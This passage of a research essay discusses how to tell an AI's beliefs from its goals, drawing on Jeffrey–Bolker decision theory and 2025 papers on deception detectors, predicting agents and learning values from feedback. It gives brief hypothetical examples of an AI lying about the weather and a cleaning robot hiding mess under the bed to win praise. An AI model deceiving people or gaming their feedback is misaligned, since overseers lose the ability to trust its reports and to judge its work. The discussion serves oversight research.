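But their reflection principle constrains only the average of the new values, which leaves the individual values almost entirely open. Suppose an AI gives "there is a diamond in the vault" a desirability of 10, and then notices that a diamond could be natural or made in a laboratory. It thinks a natural one is five times as likely. It could value both at 10, or a natural diamond at 12 and a laboratory one at 0, since 5/6 × 12 + 1/6 × 0 is also 10. Both assignments are coherent and satisfy the principle, and only the designers can say which one they meant.

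A related difficulty is saying what it means for an AI to share a person's values. Ogren sees an advantage in infra-Bayesian physicalism because every agent's values are about the same things, computations, so we can compare those values directly. In Jeffrey's theory, two agents may have different algebras of propositions. Before comparing their desirabilities, we would have to decide which of the AI's propositions correspond to which of the person's.

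### Telling an AI's beliefs from its goals

Suppose the weather agent from the earlier sections is an AI that reports good weather to be more likely than bad. If c is 0, it considers bad weather more likely and is lying, but if c is 0.5, it considers good weather more likely and is being honest. Its preferences among propositions are the same in both cases. On the view that probability and value are only two coordinates of a preference, there is no fact about whether it lied.

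Researchers who build lie detectors for AI systems face a practical version of this problem, because they need examples in which they know what the system believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares the task with interpreting a dog. We can infer what a dog believes about unattended food from its behavior because we know it wants the food. With an AI, we are often unsure of both, so many combinations of goals and beliefs fit its behavior. The best evidence of deception is an action that contradicts what the system has said it believes. Joyce's remedy for Bolker's non-uniqueness was to ask the agent which propositions it finds more probable, but this is little help when we don't know whether its answers are honest.

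Knowing the goal is not always enough either. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The observer knows what it is trying to maximise and sees the effects of each treatment on patients, including their blood pressure. The AI predicts these effects correctly. The observer wants to know what it will do for patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a good level. Two models of the AI's beliefs fit everything observed so far, but they give different expected results for the new patients:

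| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| New patients, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| New patients, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The AI will choose treatment 1 for the new patients if it has the first model and treatment 0 if it has the second. This uncertainty is separate from the freedom in Bolker's theorem, since the utilities are known and the models differ only about what would happen if something fixed the patients' blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues also prove conditions under which an observer can rule out a choice in the new setting. Ruling one out is easier if the condition the change imposes was already common in the original data, so observing a system in more varied conditions can help.

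Another approach assumes that the system is competent. *General agents contain world models* (2025) notes that we may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to a system that acts at random, so being able to assign them does not show that the system has learned anything. The paper instead starts with an agent that succeeds at its goals and uses the agent's policy to recover how its environment actually works. This shows what a capable agent must have learned, but not where its beliefs are mistaken.

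If we know only a system's behaviour, even how it updates its beliefs can depend on which goal we attribute to it. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, interpret systems as trying to achieve some success at least once, without necessarily finding out whether they have. Beliefs and goal form a single object in their framework, and they don't think the two can easily be separated. Every system has at least a trivial interpretation of this kind, and usually has several.

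For example, suppose a robot has to deliver a leaflet to one of two houses and never learns whether it chose correctly. It thinks the left house is 60% likely to be the correct one, so it goes there first and then to the other house. We could say that after the first visit it assumes it has failed, and is therefore certain that the other house is correct. McGregor and colleagues prove that we can always describe an optimal system as updating in this way, on its observations and the assumption that it has not yet succeeded. But we could also predict the same route by saying that the robot still thinks the left house is 60% likely to be correct and cares only about the first successful delivery, so it would gain nothing by going back there.

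The problem also arises when an AI tries to learn what people want. Someone may praise a cleaning robot because the room looks tidy, unaware that the robot has pushed everything under the bed. Her praise reflects what she believes about the room as well as what she values, and a system that ignored her beliefs would conclude that she doesn't mind the mess. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) examines how much we could infer about a person's values from her feedback if we had a model of her beliefs. Even then, several sets of values may fit the feedback, and we can tell how good an outcome is for her only if it is equally good according to all of them.
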